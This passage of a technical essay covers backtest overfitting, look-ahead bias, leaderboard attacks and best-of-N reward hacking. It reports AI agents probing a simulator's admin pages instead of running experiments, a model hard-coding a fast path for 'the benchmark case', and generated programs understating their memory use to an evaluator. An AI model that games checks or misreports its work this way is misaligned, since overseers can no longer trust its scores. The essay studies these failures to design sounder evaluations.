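In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the researcher could still find a good classifier. These experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, because the proof needs a very large holdout. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing answers within 0.1 with 95% confidence for 1,000 questions and a budget of ten would require about 17 million held-out observations, while ten years of daily returns provide about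 2,500. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives explicit error bounds for Thresholdout, but with a threshold of 0.04, one of them can't be tighter than about 0.18 at 95% confidence, however large the holdout.

The proof also assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, which isn't true of market returns. It further assumes that each question is about an average of numbers between 0 and 1, which a Sharpe ratio is not. Traders can still limit what they learn from each test, but the proof's guarantee won't apply. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that accepts a wider range of hypotheses, in which researchers explore one set of data and use the holdout only to confirm their findings before publication.

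### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem with their public leaderboards. Competitors submit predictions, see their scores on hidden labels, and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill. The competitor submits many random sets of yes-or-no predictions, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote.

With 4,000 hidden labels, the best of 1,000 random submissions should score about 52.6%. The majority vote should score about 61%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Under this attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the error from picking the best submission grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

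The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. This hides most of the feedback from the attacker, because each published improvement makes the next one harder to reach by luck. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

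Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the published best score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. The error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels and grows only slowly with the number of submissions. It holds for any method the competitor uses. Unlike Thresholdout, the Ladder has no budget that can run out, but it doesn't estimate the accuracy of submissions that fail to improve on the best.

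This guarantee is also loose at realistic sizes. For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the bound on the error is about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence, which wouldn't rule out the attack's false gain of 11 points. In simulations of the attack, though, the Ladder's error was no larger than luck would produce among that many random submissions. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. Because that contest had little overfitting, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to rankings that are already sound, but doesn't show whether it would fix badly overfitted ones.

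A trading firm could use the same rule by giving the held-out data to a separate team that reports a result only when a new strategy clearly beats the current one. The team would need to count all the researchers who see its reports. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. So ten researchers who each received separate reports and shared them would need about ten times as much held-out data as one researcher for the same protection.

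## Errors in the backtest that statistical correction does not catch

A flaw in the simulation usually stays the same from one period to the next, so a strategy that profits from it will do about as well on held-out data. Correcting for the number of trials doesn't help either, because the false profit would be there even if the researcher had tested only one strategy.

### How a flawed simulation turns a loss into a profit

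One such flaw is look-ahead, where the backtest uses information a trader would not have had yet. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule on American stocks from January to November 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut.

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, which pairs a 16:05 headline with that day's closing price, set at 16:00. With this matching, and trades from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang used publication times and traded from the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

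The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close. They earned 103.0 basis points per trade when the backtest used calendar dates and lost 8.3 when it used publication times. If each led to one trade, the other 266 trades lost about 15 basis points on average even in the flawed backtest. Testing on other years wouldn't have revealed the error. Wang tested both methods on good and bad news about earnings and company forecasts in 2020, 2022 and 2026, and calendar dates gave the higher return in all 12 comparisons.

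In Wang's test, AI trading agents made a false profit only when they saw news early and also traded at a price that was no longer available. When Wang showed them the evening's headlines early but filled their orders at the next open, their returns did not measurably improve, because the opening price already reflected the news.

F-Squared, an American investment firm, sold investors a strategy whose backtest contained look-ahead. Fortune (2014) reports that the backtest applied buy and sell signals a week before the model would have produced them, which raised the backtested return from 38% to 135%. According to the SEC, the American market regulator, the firm also advertised the strategy as "not backtested".

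The choice of stocks can also leak future information into a backtest. Wang's agents chose from 56 of today's large companies, which are on the list partly because they did well. An equal-weighted portfolio of these stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Equal weighting might explain some of that gap, but in 2026, when the list contained little hindsight, the stocks returned 11.4% and the fund 12.1%. Across all three years, the stocks the agents bought beat the fund by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but this is little evidence of skill, because the stocks they sold also beat it by 0.94%.

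Other backtests assume trades that no market would allow, such as filling every order at the last observed price. These assumptions can change which strategy ranks first. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran 12 trading policies on identical synthetic prices and changed only the rules for filling orders. In volatile markets with two assets, adding a delay and more realistic costs moved the top policy to sixth place and the ninth to second. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In calm markets it was 0.82. Each run had only 12 decisions, so these estimates are rough, and the rankings agreed much better in volatile markets with ten assets.

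Large orders also move the price against the trader. Wang's simulator estimates this market impact as

impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, market impact costs 2 basis points on an order for 0.01% of the day's volume and 20 basis points on an order for 1%. A strategy that earns 10 basis points per trade before impact is therefore profitable at the smaller size and loses money at the larger one, but a backtest that omits impact shows the same percentage profit for both.

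### Why a search finds these flaws

Exploiting a simulator flaw is more like reward hacking than lucky selection is, because it is a repeatable way to score well without achieving the true objective. A strategy that scored well by luck loses its advantage on new data.

More searching raises the best score that luck alone can produce and makes the search more likely to include a strategy that benefits from an error in the backtest. The best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.46 over five years. If a look-ahead error gives just one of them a simulated ratio of 3, that strategy will almost always win the search, and it should score about 3 again on held-out data. This can happen without anyone knowing about the error.

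AI agents can also look for flaws. *CausalGame* (2026) tests whether agents can work out cause and effect by running experiments in a simulated game. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest coding model in the test, often probed the simulator's web interface instead of doing the experiments. The researchers became suspicious when some agents' reports contained too much information about the hidden scenario. They fixed the leak by masking the experiment's identifier and blocking access to the simulator's administrative pages. Correcting the agents' scores for luck would not have fixed it.

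### A strategy that knew the next day's return

Gencay tested statistical corrections on an extreme case of look-ahead, a strategy deliberately given each stock's return for the following day. He ran it on 453 large American stocks, with trading costs included. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period, 2017–2021, and 51.5 in the held-out period, 2022–2025. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible value.

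The correction rightly ruled out luck. By the formula for the expected maximum, it would take more than 10^1,300 independent trials to produce a ratio of 34.7 over five years by luck. The score was still worthless as evidence of skill.

Anyone who knows markets would suspect an error behind a ratio of 34.7, and Gencay says the planted strategy does not model subtler leaks. Those are more dangerous in practice because a timing error that raised a ratio from 0.5 to 2 could also pass the correction, and it would look like a good discovery.

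Gencay then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compose 100 strategies, using hints such as "momentum" and "low volatility". The winner of 102 recorded trials bet against recent price moves and used trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The threshold for luck was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, short of the required 0.95. In the held-out period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It gained 4.7% over four years, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

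The search's probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01, because the winner was ranked against candidates that mostly lost money. Gencay calculated this probability only from the design period, so it couldn't reflect a change in the market after 2021.

| Strategy | Design Sharpe ratio | Held-out Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of backtest overfitting | What exposed the problem |
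|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted next-day returns | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 | – | Checking the inputs |
| GPT-4.1, best of 102 trials | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 | Deflation and held-out data |
| Claude Sonnet 5, best of a similar search | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 | All three statistical tests |
| GPT-4.1, five searches of 18 trials | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | Deflation only |
| AI search on 39 funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | – | 0.80 | Overfitting probability and held-out data |

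The five shorter searches all produced similar strategies, which deflation rejected even though they gained 26–33% in the held-out period. The rejection may have been too strict, but the strategies' held-out Sharpe ratios were close to the 0.60 from simply holding the stocks, so the gains are weak evidence of skill.

The study has one author and tests one system, with two language models that are no longer among the strongest. The AI searches could use only price and volume data, and stronger models with more information might find better strategies. The result for the planted strategy should apply much more widely, because it follows from how the corrections work.

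### What language models remember about the market

Gencay's agents couldn't use future prices as inputs, but the underlying models had probably been trained on text about much of the test period. Memory of that text should only have helped the agents, so it doesn't explain their failure, but it could explain an apparent success in other backtests.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3. The models averaged 93% on questions about how stocks had reacted to particular events, and 85% on questions such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day, where full credit required an answer within 1%.

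The researchers also tested five published trading systems using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared April–September 2021 with July–December 2024, two periods in which the market rose by about 13–14%. The systems' total returns were 50–72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower. GPT-4o's memory of the earlier period is a plausible cause, but six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely, and the systems' developers may have tuned them to earlier markets.

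In a third test, the researchers altered the systems' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing price histories with random walks. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. A model that has memorized the outcome would behave this way, but so would one that recommends buying famous stocks regardless of the news. Repeating the test on dates after the training cutoff would have helped distinguish these explanations.

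In the last test, two small models were deliberately trained to memorize stock data from 2020 to 2022. This raised their accuracy on the first half of 2022 from 52% and 55% to 72% and 77%, but their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

A model's memory of the market doesn't always improve its trading, though. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 classify headlines as good or bad for a stock, then simulated buying on good news and selling short on bad news. They repeated the test with company and product names replaced by "Blahblahblah". Within the model's training period, hiding the names raised the average daily return from 25.08 to 30.97 basis points on headlines collected from the web, and from 10.74 to 13.84 on Reuters headlines. Only the Reuters difference was significant at the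 5% level.

Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company interfered with the model's predictions more than specific memories helped them. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the news bad for Allergan, but rated it good when the name was hidden. Allergan's stock rose 6%, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have remembered the collapse, but a one-day trade depended on the initial rise.

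Wang found a similar gap between memory and performance in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Given no data, the model guessed how stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25. Yet showing the model real company names didn't improve its forecasts.

Comparing models trained on text up to different dates measures the effect more directly. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this and found that a strategy's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65 when its model had been trained on later text. With a second family of models, the ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.46, and a third showed no clear gain. The inflation varies so much between models that no standard discount will correct for it.

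### Hiding names and testing after the cutoff

Anonymizing the data takes little effort, but it often fails to hide the company. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names from news and asked models to pick the right company from four candidates. Commercial models were right in 62–74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text. Details such as a drug approval or the number of stores can identify a firm. Dates can also reveal the answer, so *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) hides names and dates both separately and together to show how much each contributes.

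Hiding names also removes useful information. A plan to lay off 10,000 people could mean that a retailer is failing or that a profitable technology company is cutting costs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had a model predict credit downgrades from company conference calls held after its training cutoff. The model predicted better from the original transcripts than from the anonymized ones, even though it couldn't have memorized the outcomes. A drop in performance after anonymization can therefore come from lost information as well as from removing look-ahead.

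Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead reduce the influence of remembered outcomes while the model is answering. They tested five small models, and the largest average cut in simulated returns was 67% for years covered by a model's training data. The three larger models' results barely changed on data from 2025, which came after their training. This suggests the method mostly removed the effect of memory and left the models' other abilities intact, although the test covered only five very large companies.

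Testing only on dates after the training cutoff is the most reliable of these remedies, provided the developer states the cutoff correctly, but it leaves only a short record to test on. Nine months of data give a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.15, and switching to a newer model usually means starting the record again.

### Differences between backtesting engines

Even with correct data, the software that simulates the trades can be wrong. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five backtesting engines, using the same prices and stated costs for 2020–2024. All five engines gave identical results for the one strategy with no trading costs. With costs, the largest difference in total return between engines was below 0.5% for 12 of the 15 strategies, but it reached 3.71% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every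 month. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five engines.

Yin and colleagues equate the 3.71% with $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. This annual figure is too high, because the difference built up over five years.

These figures come from engines that had passed quality control. The researchers excluded three others and repaired one of the five, Backtrader, which by default divides the commission rate by 100. Suppose a strategy replaces its whole portfolio every month, at a cost of 0.18% on each purchase and sale. It pays about 4.3% a year in costs, but Backtrader would charge about 0.04%. If the strategy earns 3% a year before costs, it loses 1.3% after them, while the backtest shows a profit of almost 3%. Another engine, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without reporting an error.

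Yin and colleagues recommend checking a backtest on at least two other engines built in different ways. This can catch errors in the code but not in data that all the engines share. For example, their own data include only stocks with complete price histories. They write that this eliminates survivorship bias, but excluding companies that disappeared causes it. The bias matters little when comparing engines, but it would inflate the strategies' returns in all of them.

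### Preventing and detecting leaks

Readers often can't check published results for these problems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 AI trading systems. Only 50 reported splitting their data in time order, 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, 47 reported trading costs, and 47 reported rules for filling orders.

Preventing look-ahead in the data requires point-in-time records, which show what was available on each date. They include companies that later failed, original figures instead of later revisions, and the time each item came out. If a time is missing, the safe choice is to assume the information arrived late. Wang treats a headline with a date but no time as arriving at the end of that day.

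The simulator can also prevent look-ahead by restricting the inputs agents can use. Gencay's agents build strategies from an approved list of inputs instead of writing code. None of these inputs uses future data, and the engine trades on each day's signals only from the next day. This is safer than a prompt telling the agent to avoid look-ahead, though it limits the strategies an agent can invent. It also depends on the list being correct, since a mislabeled input would leak future data into every strategy that used it.

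Wang's benchmark tests for leaks of future data by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If this changes any of the agent's inputs up to that day, future data has leaked into them. Wang planted 48 leaks to evaluate the test. The first version missed 12 of them because it checked fixed days on which the agents often made no decision. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, the test caught all 48, with no false alarms.

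In an independent reimplementation, a second person codes the strategy and simulator again from a written description, ideally without seeing the original code. If they also rebuild the data from the original sources, they may catch errors that changing the backtesting engine alone would miss.

Paper trading runs the strategy on live data with simulated orders. It removes look-ahead because the future data don't exist yet, and it can expose a large leak fairly quickly. Wang's headline rule earned 38.7 basis points more per trade in the flawed backtest than in the correct one. If returns on individual trades are independent with a standard deviation of 2%, that gap would reach two standard errors after about 107 trades, or roughly two and a half months at the rule's usual pace. But simulated orders can't show whether real ones would have been filled or how far they would have moved the price.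 Measuring those effects requires real orders close to the size the trader plans to use.

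## When the search can influence its own test

The corrections for luck described so far apply after a search has finished. The searcher looks for the highest raw score, and someone else then estimates how much of it is due to luck. Because an AI agent can run a hundred backtests in about an hour, a developer might build the correction into the search. The search would then accept a strategy only if it beat the best score expected from luck, and could stop early when nothing came close. But that threshold depends on the candidates the search has tried, so the search may be able to lower it without finding a better strategy.

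Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested this arrangement, called in-loop deflation, in a follow-up to the study with the planted strategy. The threshold is the one in the deflated Sharpe ratio, recalculated after every trial:

threshold = s × K(N)

As before, s is the standard deviation of the recorded Sharpe ratios, and K(N) is the factor that rises with the number of trials. The search accepts a candidate if its Sharpe ratio beats both this threshold and the best score so far, and checks the winner again at the end. This rule is more lenient than requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, because a score exactly at the threshold has a deflated ratio of 0.5.

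### How mediocre trials lower the threshold

Suppose a search has run N trials and adds one whose score equals their mean. The new trial adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but the sample variance is now that sum divided by N instead of N − 1. This multiplies the standard deviation by √((N − 1)/N), a relative fall of about 1/(2N).

The extra trial also raises K(N). For large N, K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), which rises by a fraction 1/(2N ln N) with one more trial. Adding the two effects gives

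relative change in threshold ≈ −(1 / 2N) × (1 − 1 / ln N)

This is negative whenever N is above e (about 2.7). At N = 100, the standard deviation falls by 0.50% and K(N) rises by 0.11%, so the threshold falls by 0.39%. With the exact formula for K(N), the threshold falls by 0.36%.

One such trial has little effect, but many add up. If the Sharpe ratios of 100 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 1.27. Adding 30 trials with average Sharpe ratios lowers it to 1.15. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 would then pass instead of failing, although luck contributed just as much to its score as before.

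At N = 100, an added trial lowers the threshold if its score is within about 0.85 standard deviations of the mean, as about 60% of normally distributed scores are. In an ordinary search, the less common extreme scores more than offset this, so the threshold slowly rises. A search can push it down by producing too many near-average candidates, most easily by slightly varying earlier ones.

Counting only the effective number of independent trials would make this easier. Near-copies reduce both that number and the standard deviation, so both parts of the threshold would fall. Gençay therefore uses the raw count during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

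### Fifty-three searches with and without the threshold

In each search, a language model (GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5) proposed about 100 strategies. A program backtested each one, and a critic step used the results to guide the next proposal. Most searches used the same 453 American stocks as the earlier study, and some used 39 exchange-traded funds. Gençay fixed the protocol before the first run and judged every search by its strategy's Sharpe ratio on held-out years, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

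All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy. Of the 37 with it, 36 reported finding nothing they could certify. The one strategy that passed had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The confidence interval for the held-out Sharpe ratio included zero in all 53 searches.

These intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large edges. The best groups of searches had median held-out ratios of about 0.77, but none of their strategies passed the threshold. Some of those strategies could have had a real edge, although holding all the stocks earned a ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

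The threshold was probably also stricter than its formula suggests. Among independent worthless strategies, the best score beats its expected value more than 40% of the time, but here only one winner in 37 did. One reason is that the candidates were so similar that a hundred trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams. A threshold based on an effective number of trials would have been 0.19 to 0.36 lower. Gençay did not plant a strategy with a real edge in any search, so the study can't show how many good strategies such a threshold would reject.

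The same limitation applies to its finding about cost. In three searches, Gençay added a rule that stopped the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials, cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and also certified nothing. The rule saves money when there is nothing to find, but it would also stop a search too early if its first good idea came at trial 20.

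### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence is a floor on the standard deviation. Gençay set it at about 0.35, using the spread of scores in eight earlier searches, so the threshold after 100 trials can't be lower than 0.88. The second defence is to keep the threshold at the highest value it has reached, so it can't fall.

To test them, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-copies with close to average scores at the 30th trial.

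| Threshold | Median change during the 30 added trials | Searches that accepted a strategy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −0.18 | 4 of 12 |
| Floor on the standard deviation | −0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Threshold that can't fall | Never fell | 1 of 12 |

Both defences work, but they make the test more conservative. The floor is the milder of the two and affected only 5 of the 37 searches. If the threshold can't fall, one terrible early candidate can keep it too high for the rest of the search. This also discourages exploration once the search has a strategy it could certify, because testing an unusual candidate may raise the threshold permanently, while testing a mediocre one won't.

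A script inserted the near-copies in this test, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not that models exploit it. To test whether they do, Gençay compared searches in which the critic was shown the threshold with searches in which it wasn't. With no defence, 69% of candidates were near-copies when the critic was shown the threshold and 65% when it wasn't. The figure was 64% with a threshold that couldn't fall, and also 64% when the critic was told only whether a candidate had clearly improved on the best so far, as in the Ladder.

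The 4-point difference is in the predicted direction, but each group had only three searches, all with GPT-4.1. Under two other definitions of a near-copy, the difference shrank to 1 point and to zero. The result is weak evidence that the model responded to the incentive. Claude Sonnet 5 saw the threshold only in searches where the threshold couldn't fall, so the study doesn't show whether that model would exploit a threshold that could.

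### New data for each decision

The threshold has to adapt because the search scores every candidate on the same data. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) describes a loop that avoids this by fixing each candidate before seeing the data that will decide whether to accept it. In simulations, a candidate that wasn't good enough passed 0.05% of the time under this rule. The rate rose to 3.8% when the program picked the best of 64 variants using the decision data and then tested it on the same data. It fell back to 0.06% when the program picked the variant the same way but tested it on new data. The search can therefore adapt freely, provided the final test uses new data.

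But new data of the same kind can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. In another of Guo's simulations, some changes improved a model both on its development data and in a second environment, while others improved it on the development data but made it worse in the second environment. A statistically valid test on the development data alone accepted both kinds, and on average 62% of the changes it accepted did not improve the model in both.

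Traders rarely have new data for every decision. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) describes a trading search that instead makes its correction between cycles. It compares each cycle's best score with the best scores from equally large searches on shuffled data. Any change to the search's rules takes effect only in the next cycle. The search therefore has fewer chances to respond to the correction, though it can still adapt from one cycle to the next.

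Stricter acceptance rules don't always produce a better final result. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) notes that a stronger correction can block useful changes as well as ones that only appear useful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested several stricter rules in loops where a language model repeatedly revises the instructions for a task, and none improved the outcome of whole runs.

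### Programs fitted to a benchmark's settings

Models have exploited tests much more clearly when they write the programs being tested. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up programs for graphics chips on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the current program, and the new version replaced the old one if it ran faster on a few fixed configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After the last round, Gallego tested the final program once on a configuration not used during the search.

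The searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting version on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) did not keep that gain on the held-out configuration, though nobody had asked the models to exploit the test.

Nine of the 16 were fitted to the measured configurations. In one task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. The program became 8.1 times faster on those configurations but slightly slower than the original at degree 3. The instructions forbade hard-coding such values, so the program read the degree at runtime and used the fast path when it was 2.

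Two more programs gave wrong results on the held-out configuration, including one that was 36 times faster on the measured configurations. Three used strategies that suited only the measured sizes or data. The last two were harmless cases in which the hardware left no room for further improvement.

Very little of this is luck. Repeated timings of the same program usually varied by less than 1%, and a program with a special path for degree 2 will be fast at degree 2 every time.

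The held-out test also failed when the instructions disclosed what it would contain. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally named the held-out configuration, and four winning programs passed with code written specifically for it. Gallego then repeated these searches with and without the disclosure. Removing the disclosure eliminated the code that depended on it, but only one result clearly got worse. GPT-5.5's program for an encryption task went from 2.3 times faster than the original on the held-out configuration to about a third slower.

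Gallego also proves a limit on how far a measured score can be trusted after a search has received feedback. If a search receives k bits of feedback from N randomly drawn test configurations, then with probability 1 − β the score overstates the truth by at most

range of scores × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

If each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new version won, the rounds leak ten bits in total. With three configurations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.33 times the whole range of possible scores, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The bound covers the worst case, and an actual search may exploit the feedback less.

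The study used one type of chip and mostly one search per model and task, so the 30% is a rough figure. A language model classified the failures by cause, and a second one agreed on 15 of 21 cases, so the breakdown of causes is less reliable than the failure count.

A candidate can also influence its score by giving the evaluator false information. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search in which a language model wrote programs to decide which data a computer keeps in fast memory. The evaluator relied on each program's own report of how much extra memory it used, and the programs consistently understated it. This was part of the reason the best ones appeared 3% to 5.1% better than a standard rule.

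### Heavy optimization against a trading simulator

In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) used several language models to rewrite parts of a Bitcoin trading program. Each search scored between 743 and 1,059 versions by their simulated profit in 2024. The researchers then tested the winners on data from January to October 2025.

| What the models could change | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 | Daily profit in 2025 as a share of 2024 |
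|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting strategy) | 4.81 | 3.82 | 73% |
| Position sizes | 4.83 | 4.45 | 66% |
| Order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | 70% |
| Both | 6.51 | 5.11 | 63% |
| Both, and the forecast's inputs | 8.85 | 5.65 | 51% |

The starting strategy did not come from the search, yet its daily profit also fell by about a quarter in 2025, so only the last row shows much sign of selection bias. That row's Sharpe ratio of 5.65 is still about five standard errors above zero, and the search never used the 2025 data. Kvasiuk and colleagues conclude that the gains come from real research and not from trying many versions. Luck is a poor explanation, but their calculation overstates the evidence against it. They compare the winner's profit with the random variation in the starting strategy's profit, although the winner traded about 15 times as much.

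The 2025 test used the same simulator as the search, so it can't detect a strategy that profits from the simulator's errors. The simulator fills an order completely whenever the price passes the order's limit. Its prices combine several exchanges, so a brief low on one exchange can fill an order that a real trader would have placed on another. The winner in the last row earned about 2 basis points per dollar traded in 2025, so its profit would disappear if real orders did worse than simulated ones by that amount.

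The largest profit came from changing only how the program placed its orders, which raised profit in the 2025 test from $47,000 to $1.2 million. The improvement may be real, but order placement is also where errors in the simulated fills would matter most. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't transfer directly to live trading.

They also ran a search that scored only the forecast of price changes. One part of the score, called ICIR, rewarded forecasts whose accuracy varied little from day to day. The winning program limited extreme input values, and the stated purpose, in a code comment, was to "stabilize ICIR". Limiting extreme values is a common and often sensible step, so this isn't necessarily reward hacking. The new forecast was more accurate in 2025, but with the original trading settings it reduced profit from $47,000 to $28,000. After the researchers retuned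 the settings for both forecasts, the new one earned $160,000 and the old one $103,000.

### Analysing a check before a search optimizes against it

Before putting a check inside a search, the designer should look for the easiest way to pass it without improving the candidate. The easiest way to pass Gençay's threshold is to add mediocre trials, and for Gallego's speed test it is to write a special code path for the measured configurations. The designer can then try the shortcut, as Gençay did with the inserted near-copies, and see whether a defence stops it. Designers should do the same analysis before training against a model's written reasoning, because a penalty can teach the model to hide a shortcut instead of avoiding it.

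The evidence for this precaution is uneven. The dilution effect follows from arithmetic, but GPT-4.1 barely responded to it, if at all. Gallego's programs show that capable models find shortcuts without being asked to, at least when they write the code and can see which settings the test uses. MadEvolve's results don't show whether its programs exploited the simulator, because every test took place inside it.

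At least one measurement should therefore stay outside the search loop, and it should differ from the score in whatever the search could exploit. Gallego's held-out configurations exposed the special paths because they changed the settings. For MadEvolve's trading programs, the outside measurement would have to include real orders.

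## When more optimization helps and when it does harm

When a trader searches among worthless strategies, the winner leads only by luck, so searching harder brings no benefit. A language model's answers differ in quality, so choosing among them by an imperfect score can bring real improvement, even though luck also affects which answer wins. Whether searching harder helps depends on the errors in the score.

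### Choosing under normal noise

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed, and a grader's score adds independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. An answer's score should then be shrunk toward the average in the same way as a backtest's Sharpe ratio. If quality and error have equal variances, on average half of an answer's measured advantage is real.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. If true quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.6 and an expected true quality of 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.5 and 2.7. The score overstates quality by more after the larger search, but the chosen answer is also better. A growing gap between score and true quality therefore does not show that optimization has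 become harmful. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, true quality can never fall as the score rises if this is the only kind of error.

### Best-of-N and the tail of the error

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens under other kinds of error. They rank the possible answers to a prompt by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that position. The expected quality of the best of N answers is

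V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weight N u^(N−1) is the derivative of u^N, the chance that all N answers fall below position u. With N = 1, every position counts equally, so the result is the average over all answers. With N = 64, about half of the weight is on the top 1% of answers. In general, the result depends mainly on the top 1/N of answers, so a reward model can rank most answers well and still choose badly when N is large. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current best, so V(N) can fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the result, because only their order matters.

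Whether quality falls at the highest scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half the answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. A score of 5 then comes from either a good answer with an error of 4 or a bad answer with an error of 5. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for four kinds of error.

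| Score | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Normal, twice as large for bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | About 0% |

With normal errors, an error of 5 is far rarer than an error of 4, and each further unit reduces the likelihood by a larger factor. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from good answers, and quality keeps rising with N, though slowly. With Laplace errors, each further unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9. A very high score is then little evidence of quality, and as N grows the result falls back to the 50% that random choice would give. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N for the heavy-tailed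 errors in the table is 11.

In the last column, bad answers have the largest errors and come to make up most of the highest scores as N grows, so best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random. Reward hacking resembles this case, since an answer that exploits the grader is a bad answer with a large error in its favor. Gui and colleagues simulated six versions of it with different amounts of noise, and in four of them quality peaked and then fell before N reached 512. One of the four had a rank accuracy of 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5, so an ordinary accuracy test might not have caused concern.

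A small test can't rule out rare bad answers that score highly. If one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a top score because of a scoring flaw, choosing the highest-scoring answer will select such an answer 0.3% of the time from 32 answers and 63% of the time from 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of results from samples of up to N answers can guarantee that quality will keep rising in larger samples.

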